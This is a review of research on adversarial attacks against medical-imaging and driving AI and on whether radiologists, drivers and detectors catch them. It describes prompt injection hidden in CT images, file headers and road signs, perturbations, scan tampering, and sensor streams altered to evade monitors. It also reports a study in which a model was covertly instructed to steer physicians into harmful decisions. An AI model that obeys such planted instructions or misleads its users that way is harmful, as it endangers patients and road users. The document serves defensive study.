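# Human review and automated detection of adversarial manipulation in healthcare and driving

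## Manipulated inputs and the people who check for them

Adversarial manipulation means deliberately altering an image, a text or a physical scene so that an AI system makes a wrong decision. Hospitals use AI systems to read scans and draft reports, and carmakers use them to recognise signs, lanes and other vehicles. An attacker who controls the input may be able to change a diagnosis or a braking decision without touching the software. Defenders have two safeguards, detectors and reviewers. A detector is software that scores each input for signs of manipulation, separately from the model that makes the decision. A reviewer is a person, such as a radiologist, a driver or a remote operator, who checks the input or the AI system's output.

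In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it. Hospitals store scans on a central server, the picture archiving and communication system, and the attack alters them after they are taken but before anyone makes a diagnosis. A lung-cancer screening model, among the best of its day, misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered. Three radiologists also read a mix of 70 altered and 30 authentic scans, with no detector to check the scans first. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and judged 94% of those whose cancer had been removed to be healthy. After the researchers told them about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. Such errors could lead doctors to treat a healthy person or leave a sick one untreated. The team also covertly attached a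 device to a CT scanner in a working hospital and altered scans on its network.

A detector could now fill the gap in that chain, at least for some attacks. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a check that runs after the radiology model. The software disturbs the image, runs the model again and uses the difference between the two predictions to detect an attack. The researchers report unusually high detection rates, even against attackers with full access to the model. But they built the check for small, computed changes that make a model misread an image. A model that reports a painted-in tumour is reading the image correctly, so there is little reason to expect the check to catch the 2019 scans.

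*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. These attacks hide a real sign from the software or make it register a false one. Some succeeded every time against certain functions, but the success rate across all the systems was much lower than earlier laboratory work had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign's position once they have recognised it. This feature wasn't designed to detect attacks, but it presumably means that a sticker meant to hide a sign has to work during the whole approach. A driver who sees a stop sign with stickers on it can also brake, but one who relies on the car to read the sign may not.

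UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' own university, said the attack used multicoloured stickers on stop and speed-limit signs and presented the demonstration as a first. That somewhat overstates its novelty, since *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already demonstrated an attack that misled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving.

### Four kinds of manipulated input

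Researchers call all of these evasion attacks because they act on a trained model while it is in use. Corrupting a model's training data is a separate problem. The four kinds below differ mainly in whom they have to fool.

A perturbation is a small change to many pixel values, computed to make a model err. Its size, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, write this condition as ‖x̃ − x₀‖ ≤ ε, where x₀ is the genuine image and x̃ the altered one. With ε = 8/255, no pixel changes by more than 8 steps on a 255-step scale. A perturbation is designed to fool only the model and just has to go unnoticed by people. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, warn that radiologists may be unable to see it. It can still affect people through the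 model's output. *No Evidence of Disease*, for example, studies attacks on models that write chest CT reports, where the clinician would see a false statement in ordinary medical prose.

Attackers don't have to keep the perturbation size ε small. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), researchers used a generative image model to make realistic chest X-rays that sharply degraded the performance of several disease classifiers. They conclude that a clinician could still interpret such images, so this attack, too, targets the model rather than the clinician.

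In a physical attack, someone places a printed patch, sticker or marking in the real scene. The target is again the model, and a passer-by will usually see the sticker and still read the sign. Some attacks are designed to be less noticeable to people, such as the altered signs in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, which carried changes tailored to speed-limit signs.

Content tampering means adding, removing or fabricating what an image shows, as with the tumours above. It targets both the model and the reviewer, and it is the only one of the four that makes the reviewer's own reading of the image a source of error.

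Prompt injection is text, hidden or in plain view, that a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as words) follows as an instruction. Behrends (2026), in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, reports an example from a radiology congress in Vienna in which an abdominal CT image contained an instruction to ignore the disease and call the organ healthy. Such text can be tiny or almost the same shade as its background. It can also be placed in PDFs or in the headers of medical image files, which a radiologist has little reason to open. The attack targets the model, but it also depends on people not noticing the text. Hiding the text from people is harder on the road, because a camera can only pick up words that are large enough for people to read as well. According to MotorBiscuit, researchers who used printed signs for prompt injection succeeded in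 81.8% of their tests on driverless cars and 68.1% of those on drone landings.

### Noticing the alteration and deciding rightly

A reviewer's job may be to notice that someone altered the input or to reach the right decision despite the alteration, and a person can do well at one and fail at the other. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list spotting malicious manipulation and detecting inaccurate outputs as separate parts of human oversight.

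McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) state in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* that users generally cannot detect perturbed images and so rely on explanation maps, which mark the regions a model used. Attackers can falsify those maps as well. But a perturbed scan still shows what it showed before, so a radiologist who reads it before seeing the model's answer is about as likely to diagnose it correctly as an unaltered scan, even without suspecting manipulation.

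The two jobs are hard to separate when the content has been tampered with. A radiologist who carefully reads a falsified scan will reach the false diagnosis unless they notice the tampering or have other evidence, such as an earlier scan or a repeat. Even a radiologist who knows that an attacker has erased something does not yet know what was there.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) measured both harmful decisions and suspicion of manipulation. In the experiment, 225 physicians worked through cases in their own field, neurocritical care, with the help of an AI model. Unknown to the physicians, the researchers had instructed the model to steer them towards harmful choices in one condition and towards correct ones in the other. Under the hostile instructions, 49% of decisions were harmful, compared with 2% under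 the helpful ones. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians in the study suspected systematic steering. The researchers manipulated the assistant and not the case material, so the figures do not carry over directly to altered scans. They do show that people can make wrong decisions without suspecting anything, so a study of reviewers needs to measure both how often they raise an alarm and how often they get the diagnosis right to answer both questions.

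### Who does the checking

These arrangements are usually called "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines the term as people actively participating in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. The term covers very different working conditions.

The clinician who signs off each case has the best conditions for catching a manipulated input. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a tool marks suspect regions on a head CT scan and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor then interprets the scan and decides on treatment, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions afterwards. The clinician can see the image itself and has some freedom to disagree with the tool. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own checking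 would have shown it to be wrong. Some tools also act before the clinician does. UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* describes a trial at five English hospital trusts in which software picked out abnormal X-rays so that a radiologist could read them early. If an attacker made an abnormal X-ray look normal to such software, a radiologist would still read it, but it would not be moved up the queue.

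Drivers have less time to check. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the driver supervises continuously and should notice a misread sign without being prompted. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must resume control (a "takeover") when the system requests it. If the system misreads a sign with full confidence, it does not request a takeover.

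Remote operators face the same gap from further away. When a robotaxi cannot resolve a situation, it contacts a person who sees the street through the vehicle's sensors. That person may have to judge strangers' intentions as well as the scene. Two men stopped a robotaxi in San Francisco in May 2026 and smashed it with a passenger inside, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). The car reportedly stayed put after one of them grabbed the bumper. The men relied on the car's caution and did not alter any of its inputs.

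### Sensitivity, false alarms and the base rate

Sensitivity is the share of manipulated inputs that a detector or reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that the detector or reviewer wrongly treats as manipulated. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are manipulated, which depends on the setting, not on who or what does the checking. The invented counts below describe a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate in a hospital where 20 scans in 10,000 are manipulated. A flag is the detector's warning.

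| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated scans | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Genuine scans | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| All scans | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 18 of the 20 manipulated scans, but reviewers receive 517 flags, and only about one in 29 points to a real manipulation. In general, with sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of flags that are correct is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). If half of the scans were manipulated, as an experimenter might arrange, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The radiologists in the 2019 experiment worked with a base rate of 70%, far higher than a hospital would expect.

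### How often it happens

Few attacks of this kind on hospitals and vehicles have been documented, and a base rate can't be estimated from them. In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* and found that they often took place in academic settings or involved no malicious attacker. They attributed the scarcity to the effort required. Computing a reliable perturbation takes detailed knowledge of the model, and an intruder who can already change a hospital's files could more easily edit the patient's record. This argument is weaker for prompt injection, which requires only a written sentence. *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* quotes Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli, a radiologist in Basel, as saying that anyone curious with an internet connection can now attempt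 what once took advanced programming.

Even so, hospitals report a different type of incident. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) covers new cybersecurity guidelines for imaging departments. The attack that Behrends recounts there in most detail, on the Irish health service in 2021, began with a phishing email and ended with encrypted systems. The hidden text in the CT image came from a research demonstration. *When AI reviews science* (2026) documents incidents of hidden prompts outside the laboratory, but they come from scientific peer review, not medicine.

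People have manipulated driverless cars on real roads, but with crude methods. Fortune (2023) reported that protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis in 2023 by setting traffic cones on their hoods. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes the case closest to a physical attack, in which a man wearing a printed stop sign brought Waymo's driverless cars to a halt. One car stopped completely and later drove on, according to CarExpert, and nobody was hurt. Fortune (2026) covered a prank that required no altered input, in which someone had 50 Waymo cars ordered to the same street. Waymo's service now runs in 11 major US cities, which gives people more cars to target.

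Incident collections cannot show how common these attacks are. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but these cover AI harms of every sort, and no one knows how many inputs the systems involved had processed. The collections are also biased towards attacks that people can see and film, such as one using a T-shirt, because a successful perturbation looks like an ordinary machine error, if anyone finds the error at all.

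The value of a defence depends on how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a hardened one that resists attacks but loses z in accuracy. If all errors are equally harmful and a fraction p of inputs are attacks, the two models perform equally well when z = A × p. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs under attack, that is a loss of 0.95 percentage points. At one attack in 10,000 inputs, it is about a hundredth of a point. As they acknowledge, assuming equal harm favours the ordinary model, because an error that an attacker chose may do far more harm than an accidental one.

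They also recommend that organisations thoroughly check a random sample of predictions, which puts a probable upper limit on the base rate, p. If an audit of 3,000 randomly chosen cases finds no manipulation, the base rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided the auditors would have recognised a manipulated case.

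## Which manipulations people can see

Whether an auditor would recognise a manipulated case depends on the kind of alteration, its size and what the auditor can compare it with. Researchers have measured this mostly with ordinary photographs and volunteers rather than scans and radiologists. The volunteers were usually looking for alterations, so their results are probably closer to a reviewer's best performance than to performance on a normal working day.

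### How large a perturbation has to be

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to say whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, the original and copies perturbed at ε = 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, for a total of 50 images. Beforehand, the researchers showed them a clean image beside a heavily perturbed one, then another clean image beside a barely perturbed one, to warn them that the task could be hard.

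The participants noticed the perturbations in over 80% of images at 8/255 and in a majority at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest ones. In the same paper, an ordinary classifier failed at much lower levels. It named the species correctly in 73.7% of clean images, in 0.15% of images at 1/255 and in none at 2/255. An attacker can therefore fool an undefended model with perturbations well below the range that people can see.

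Redgrave and Czajka conclude that resistance to small perturbations matters most where a human operator could spot the large ones. They hardened the classifier by training it on images perturbed only outside the important regions. The hardened model classified 44.0% of images correctly at a perturbation size of 1/255. At 8/255 it classified 1.6% correctly, but people notice most images perturbed that much. Hardening and human review therefore complement each other, but hardening lowered accuracy on clean images to 57.2%. If all errors are equally harmful and every attack uses 1/255, the hardened model is better than the original only when more than about 27% of inputs are perturbed.

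The bird task was also easier than real reviewing. Four in five images were perturbed, the participants had just seen examples, and each bird appeared five times, so they could compare versions from memory. A reviewer who unexpectedly encounters one manipulated scan in 500 will presumably notice a smaller share of manipulations. The 80% detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a participant who called every image perturbed would have scored 100%.

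A perturbation's size, ε, doesn't alone determine how visible it is. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew some images were perturbed identified only 27.4% of those images at ε = 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. So a hospital can't assume that its reviewers will catch perturbations larger than 4/255.

### What the reviewer has to compare with

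In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) collected about 30,000 judgements from computer science students on images from 20 published attacks. Half of the attacks were evasion attacks. The others plant a hidden trigger in a model or its training data, but the judgements on them still show what sort of alteration people notice.

One set of questionnaires put each altered image next to its original. Another showed three genuine images from the same collection for reference, and a third gave no reference. The final column below applies the results to the invented hospital from the previous section, where 20 inputs in 10,000 are manipulated.

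| Reference available | Altered images noticed | Genuine images wrongly suspected | Share of alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 1 in 35 |
| Other genuine images | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1 in 101 |
| None | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1 in 175 |

Students with no reference were the worst at telling altered images from genuine ones, although they caught slightly more altered images than students who had other genuine images to look at. Liu and colleagues take the higher catch rate as evidence against the common belief that people who don't know a dataset are easier to fool. But the false-alarm rate was also nearly twice as high, which suggests that these students were more suspicious of everything. Psychologists separate suspicion from skill with a measure called d′, equal to z(s) − z(f), where s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and z the function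 that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The pooled results give roughly 2.3 for students with the original image, 1.5 for those with other genuine images and 1.2 for those with no reference.

The side-by-side result has the least practical value, because anyone with a trusted original can use software to find every changed pixel. Reviewers more often lack the original but have earlier scans of the patient or other scans from the same machine. These scans are worth providing because they roughly halved the false alarms here.

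The averages combine attacks that the students noticed at very different rates. With genuine images for reference, they noticed 49% of the noise-like evasion attacks, most of which had a limit of 8/255, and 89% of the patches. A photograph with a colour filter of the kind found in photo apps looks like any other photograph, and only 33% to 39% noticed the filter without the original, compared with 98.6% when the two were side by side.

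Noise is easy to see against a clear sky or a white wall but hard to see in a busy scene. False alarms stayed below 5.5% for large, ordinary photographs, but without a reference image the students suspected 48.8% of the genuine images in a collection of digits on patchy coloured backgrounds. If this carries over to hospitals, many of the false alarms will be genuine scans that look odd because the patient moved or has a metal implant.

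### Patches, recolouring and redrawn images

Some patches are less conspicuous than the ones in *Hide and Seek*. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered images with clean ones and picked out one type of digital patch 94.5% of the time and another only 4.2% of the time. A sticker on a real sign also has to keep working as distance and light change, which probably makes it harder to disguise.

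Other attackers ignore the limit on pixel changes and try to make the altered image look natural by recolouring parts of it or redrawing it with a generative model. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such methods on 346 people, who rated images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers counted altered and untouched images as practically indistinguishable if they scored within 0.2 points of each other. None of the six methods came close to meeting this threshold. The most convincing one averaged −0.52, while the untouched images in the same experiment averaged 0.59.

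That is encouraging for reviewers, but the researchers attacked a hardened model, which may have required stronger alterations than an ordinary model would. The ratings also come from people who were concentrating, since the 346 participants were those left from 599 invited after drop-outs and checks of colour vision, comprehension and attention.

Subtle alterations also caused problems that a detection rate doesn't measure. In the experiments with the two methods that left the smallest gap between altered and untouched images, people gave the untouched ones scores of about 0.6 to 0.7 instead of 0.9 to 1.0, and took around 23 minutes over the task instead of 18 or 19. A few good forgeries in a reviewer's queue may therefore slow the reading of genuine cases and make the reviewer less sure of them.

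Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rate the same images. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the images from four of the methods, but to only 29% of those from the method that people found most convincing. Software and people can thus miss the same manipulations, so using both doesn't guarantee that those manipulations will be caught.

### Moving scenes

A controller that steers a vehicle or balances a machine acts on a stream of sensor readings. If an attacker distorts each reading separately, the sequence may show movement that physics doesn't allow, which people are good at seeing. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) studied alterations that keep the whole sequence plausible. They require the probability distribution of sequences under attack to stay within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the normal distribution. When the divergence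 is zero, nobody who sees only the sequence can detect the attack better than by guessing.

False readings can be undetectable. For example, suppose a system starts in state A one time in three and in state B two times in three. An attacker reports every A as B, and half of the Bs as A. The observer still sees A one time in three and B two times in three, although two-thirds of the reports are false.

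The researchers showed ten graduate students 42 short clips of two simulations, a pendulum and a pole balancing on a cart. The students first watched a video of each system working normally, then judged whether each clip showed the same system. They answered "no" for 34.2% of the unattacked clips and 32.4% of the illusory attacks, compared with 81.4% and 83.3% for two older types of attack. An automated detector, set to a false-alarm rate of 3%, flagged fewer than 4% of the illusory attacks.

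Ten people are too few to show that such attacks are invisible. The researchers found no significant difference between illusory and unattacked clips, but Fazlija and colleagues point out that in studies of this kind, failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. The pole clips lasted only ten frames, and the students rejected a third of the normal clips, so they didn't have a clear idea of what normal looked like. An operator who has watched a system for months might do better.

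The mathematical argument is stronger than the experiment, but it applies only to an observer with no other source of information. A driver can check the vehicle's cameras by looking through the windscreen, but a remote operator may have nothing to check them against and would need a second source that the attacker doesn't control.

### Whether a perturbation sways the person too

A perturbation that nobody notices can still slightly affect the reviewer's own judgement. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that perturbations which fool many different models also influence people who see the image only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) then removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

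In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed to push models towards a different wrong answer, such as "cat" or "truck". They had to choose the version that looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. With a perturbation of 2/255, they chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the perturbation and also appeared in two further experiments that used different comparisons.

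The researchers chose an odd question so that the obvious content of the picture would not decide the answer. When people had to say what a single image showed, they made few errors even at 16/255. The error rate rose noticeably only at 32/255, when people had unlimited time to choose between cat and dog. It was 13.5%, compared with 8.9% when the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down. Some of that increase may come from the perturbation hiding useful detail.

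The effect is therefore negligible when a case is clear. It could matter more for borderline findings, where a reviewer is close to 50:50 and a push of two percentage points in a chosen direction would add up over thousands of cases. However, the experiments used everyday objects and did not involve diagnosis.

Reviewers also can't be expected to work out which label an attacker wanted the model to give an image. In 2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often predict the label a machine would give to an adversarial image. A year later, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* described agreement between people and models as weak, and as close to chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answer options. The later paper tested the explanation for this agreement more directly, by varying those conditions one at a time,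 and its results give little reason to make predicting these labels part of a reviewer's job.

### What to ask of a reviewer

These results suggest that it is better to ask reviewers what they see in the input than to ask them to check it for tampering. Someone who can't see a perturbation will still usually name the content correctly, so disagreement with the model is a warning sign, though ordinary model errors also cause it. McCoppin and colleagues suggest a more detailed version of this check, in which software compares the regions people look at with those the model relied on, but they had not yet tested it.

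The table applies this to each type of manipulation. The entries for prompt injection are inferred from where the text is placed, and the entry for content tampering is based on the radiologists' results in the 2019 CT experiment.

| Manipulated input | Does the reviewer notice? | Does the reviewer decide rightly? | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation of 1/255 or 2/255 | Rarely | Almost always | Blind to the change, reads correctly |
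| Perturbation of 4/255 or more | Often, depending on the method and the image | Almost always | Helps |
| Recoloured or redrawn image | Usually, but a plausible filter can pass | Yes, if the content is still recognisable | Helps |
| Physical patch or sticker | Usually, unless it is well disguised | Yes, if the sign is still legible | Helps |
| Prompt injection in readable text | Probably, if the reviewer looks at that part of the input | Yes, from the rest of the input | Helps |
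| Prompt injection in hidden text | No | Yes, from the rest of the input | Blind to the change, reads correctly |
| Content tampering | Unreliably, even after a warning | Often not, without other evidence | Fails at both |
| Sensor stream altered to look normal | Probably not | No, without a second source | Fails at both |

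## Checking medical images and records

The evidence that radiologists miss content tampering even after a warning comes from one small experiment with lung scans. In later studies of mammograms and X-rays, more readers took part but judged only whether an image was genuine. These studies show the effect of a warning more clearly.

### Lung scans with cancers added or removed

Mirsky and colleagues recruited radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience and gave each of them 100 lung CT scans. Each scan took about ten minutes to read. The researchers asked them only to diagnose the patients in the first 80 scans, without warning them that some had been altered. The researchers had added cancers to 30 of these scans and removed every nodule (a small round growth that may be cancerous) from another 30. The remaining 20 were genuine, half with cancer and half without.

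The three radiologists read the genuine scans almost perfectly, missing one cancer in 60 readings, so poor reading doesn't explain their errors on the altered scans. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with an added tumour and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with a removed one. They thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and the more experienced radiologists judged the tumours to be more malignant. When asked afterwards, only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise where the software had erased a cancer.

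The researchers then explained the attack, gave the radiologists the last 20 scans, five of each kind, and asked them to identify which nodules were real, which were fake and where one had been removed. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of the added cancers. The warning helped very little with removed cancers. The radiologists recognised 2 of 30 removals and wrongly reported a removal in 5 of 23 judgements about untouched tissue.

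The error rates quoted earlier come from the paper's introduction. The results section gives 99.2% for added cancers and 95.8% for removed ones before the warning, and 70% and 90% after it. Part of the difference probably comes from counting patients in one section and nodules in the other. The figures from after the warning are the least certain because three radiologists read only five scans of each kind, which gives 15 readings per kind. The introduction's 60% and 87% correspond to 9 and 13 errors out of 15.

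Mirsky and colleagues argue that using more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, since the three in the study agreed closely on their diagnoses. That argument is reasonable for the readings done without a warning about manipulation, but weaker for those done with one, because one radiologist spotted something that the others apparently did not.

Cruder tampering was easy to see. The researchers pasted ready-made tumours into ten healthy scans and mixed these with ten scans of real cancers. One of the radiologists identified every pasted tumour, because the copies cut across airways or didn't match the noise around them. But the radiologist also called three of the ten real cancers fake. In a hospital where tampering is rare, a doctor who dismissed real cancers at that rate would do far more harm than the attackers.

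### Altered mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used similar software to add cancerous tissue to mammograms or remove it. Their diagnostic model misclassified 69.1% of the fakes made from images it had first classified correctly. Removal worked better than insertion. The model reported no cancer in 42 of 44 images with cancer removed, and reported cancer in 209 of 319 healthy images with cancerous tissue added.

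Five breast radiologists judged whether images were real. They caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and their overall accuracy, which includes genuine images, was 53% to 82%. They did not have to diagnose anything, so the study can't show how many of the fakes would have misled them.

In one session, the five radiologists judged 100 genuine mammograms without knowing whether any were fake. They had just looked through 100 others that they knew were genuine. Two radiologists accepted about 90% of the second set as real, but the other three accepted only 53% to 60%. A radiologist who has to ask whether an image is real may therefore doubt nearly half of a genuine set.

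In the main test, about half of the 436 images were fake. The radiologists then studied 100 training examples, each showing a real image, its altered copy and a map of the differences between them. After this training, they took a second test with new images.

| Reader's experience | Fakes caught, before and after training | Genuine images accepted, before and after | Overall accuracy, before and after |
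|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% | 61%, 58% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% | 58%, 57% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% | 67%, 75% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% | 82%, 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% | 53%, 46% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the four more experienced radiologists with little or no drawback. The figures support this for only one of them, the reader with 12 years' experience. The reader with 13 years' experience caught more fakes but also rejected more genuine images. This reader's d′, which measures the ability to tell fake images from genuine ones apart from any general tendency to call images fake, was about 0.4 both before and after training. However, the training was minimal and nobody was there to explain what to look for, so a better course might help more.

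Taking longer didn't help either. The most accurate radiologist reviewed the 436 images in 51 minutes, about seven seconds each, while the least accurate took 136 minutes.

These readers had less information than they would have in a clinic. The researchers had shrunk the images, partly to keep the software stable, and provided no patient history or earlier mammograms. Zhou and colleagues note that such records can quickly reveal that someone has swapped an image for an entirely different one.

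### Synthetic X-rays

Image generators can now produce an X-ray of a patient who doesn't exist. An intruder could put one in someone's file, or a claimant could use one as proof of a fracture. In March 2026, Mickael Tordjman and colleagues reported in the journal *Radiology* how well 17 radiologists from six countries handled a set of 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic.

The study had three phases, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The radiologists first rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing that ChatGPT had made 77 of them. After learning the purpose of the study, they sorted the same X-rays into real and synthetic with 75% mean accuracy. They then sorted 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by the specialised generator RoentGen, with 70% accuracy.

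In the first phase, seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) reported that the set contained AI-generated images. The publisher's press release, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), says that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", which is easy to misread as a share of images. It would be wrong to say that a warning raised accuracy from 41% to 75%, because only the 75% is the share of images that radiologists sorted correctly.

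Seven out of 17 is also a rough estimate, and the share among radiologists in general could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 64%. Noticing was easier in the study than it would be at work, because half the images were synthetic and the researchers asked whether anything looked unusual. But Blum reports in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* that 76% of the radiologists had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays. Radiologists who have heard of the study may be quicker to suspect something.

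Individual accuracy on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%. Experience, from none to 40 years, made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than the rest. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a larger study, in which Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams showed 30 images to 182 radiologists. The radiologists recognised 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones. Years of experience again had no effect, and radiologists with a relevant speciality were slightly more accurate. Synthetic CT scans were the hardest to recognise, and only 24% of the radiologists recognised the most convincing one, a head scan.

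Tordjman advises looking for images that are too perfect, with very smooth bones, very straight spines or unusually clean fractures. These signs may not last, because better generators have since replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the ChatGPT images. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four radiologists on X-rays from these newer generators. The radiologists caught 56.1% of the X-rays generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those made by adding a disease to a real, healthy X-ray. They wrongly suspected 7.6% of the real images.

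Starting from a real X-ray also makes fraud easier. Wang and colleagues note that someone could turn a normal X-ray of their own chest into plausible evidence of illness.

### What a warning changes

A radiologist who hasn't been warned about fakes can attribute odd texture in a scan to an innocent cause, such as patient movement or poor exposure. After a warning, the radiologist may also suspect manipulation and has a reason to report the oddity. The warning doesn't necessarily make the radiologist better at telling fake images from genuine ones. The mammogram readers, for example, doubted images in a set that contained no fakes.

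Zhou and colleagues think hospitals could tolerate the extra false alarms, because the burden of checking them may be acceptably low. Whether that burden is acceptable depends on how common tampering is. The table below applies the readers' results to the hypothetical hospital from earlier, where 20 images in 10,000 are manipulated.

| Readers and images | Fakes caught | Genuine images suspected | Share of alarms that would be correct |
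|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate mammogram reader, before training | 71% | 6% | 1 in 43 |
| Least accurate mammogram reader, before training | 44% | 39% | 1 in 443 |
| 182 radiologists, mixed images | 75.0% | 16.6% | 1 in 111 |
| Four radiologists, X-rays built on a real one | 34.0% | 7.6% | 1 in 113 |

A hospital like this might prefer a reader who raises few alarms. The mammogram reader with 12 years' experience caught only 35% of the fakes before training but accepted nearly all of the more than 200 genuine images, so an alarm from that reader would deserve attention.

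The warning in the CT experiment probably helped less with removed cancers because a removal leaves only healthy-looking lung, with nothing suspicious to examine. A radiologist who suspects an added tumour can check its edges and how it joins the surrounding tissue. To find a removal, the radiologist would have to search the whole scan for traces of editing, and has little reason to do so when the scan looks normal.

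The difference was much smaller with mammograms, where the five radiologists caught on average 46% of the fakes with added cancer and 43% of those with cancer removed. They were judging whole images rather than locating a change. The software also generated a whole new image each time, so it may have left traces away from the lesion.

Telling reviewers to watch for fakes in general therefore achieves little for the effort, particularly when tampering has erased signs of disease. It seems more sensible to teach reviewers about tampering and what to do if they suspect it, but to warn them about a case only when there is a specific reason to doubt it, such as a conflict with an earlier scan.

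### Text planted in medical images

Prompt injection adds words to an image for a model to read, without changing the medical content. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, skin photographs, endoscopy images and microscope slides. Some of the injected text was large and clear, and some was tiny or nearly the colour of its background. Hiding the text made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast made the attack much less effective against the two Claude models.

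Three studies from 2026 extended this work. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put false status messages on 100 clips of operations and colonoscopies. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) describes an attack on magnified photographs of 52 moles and melanomas that used a single word contradicting the true diagnosis. The word appeared in small type in a corner, in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored with the image) or in both. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) inserted text into brain MRI studies, either as a visible radiology report or in a form they describe as imperceptible to human reviewers.

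| Study | Models tested | Without the attack | Under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusmann and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Reka Core | Missed 17% to 41% of lesions | Missed 57% to 92% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o4-mini-high, Qwen 2.5-VL | 65% to 80% correct | 16% to 50% correct with a message on screen throughout |
| *AI in Dermato-Oncology* | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 58% to 62% correct | 0% to 2% correct |
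| Akbasli and colleagues | Ten models, none validated for clinical diagnosis | 69% correct (median) | 43% correct (median) with hidden text |

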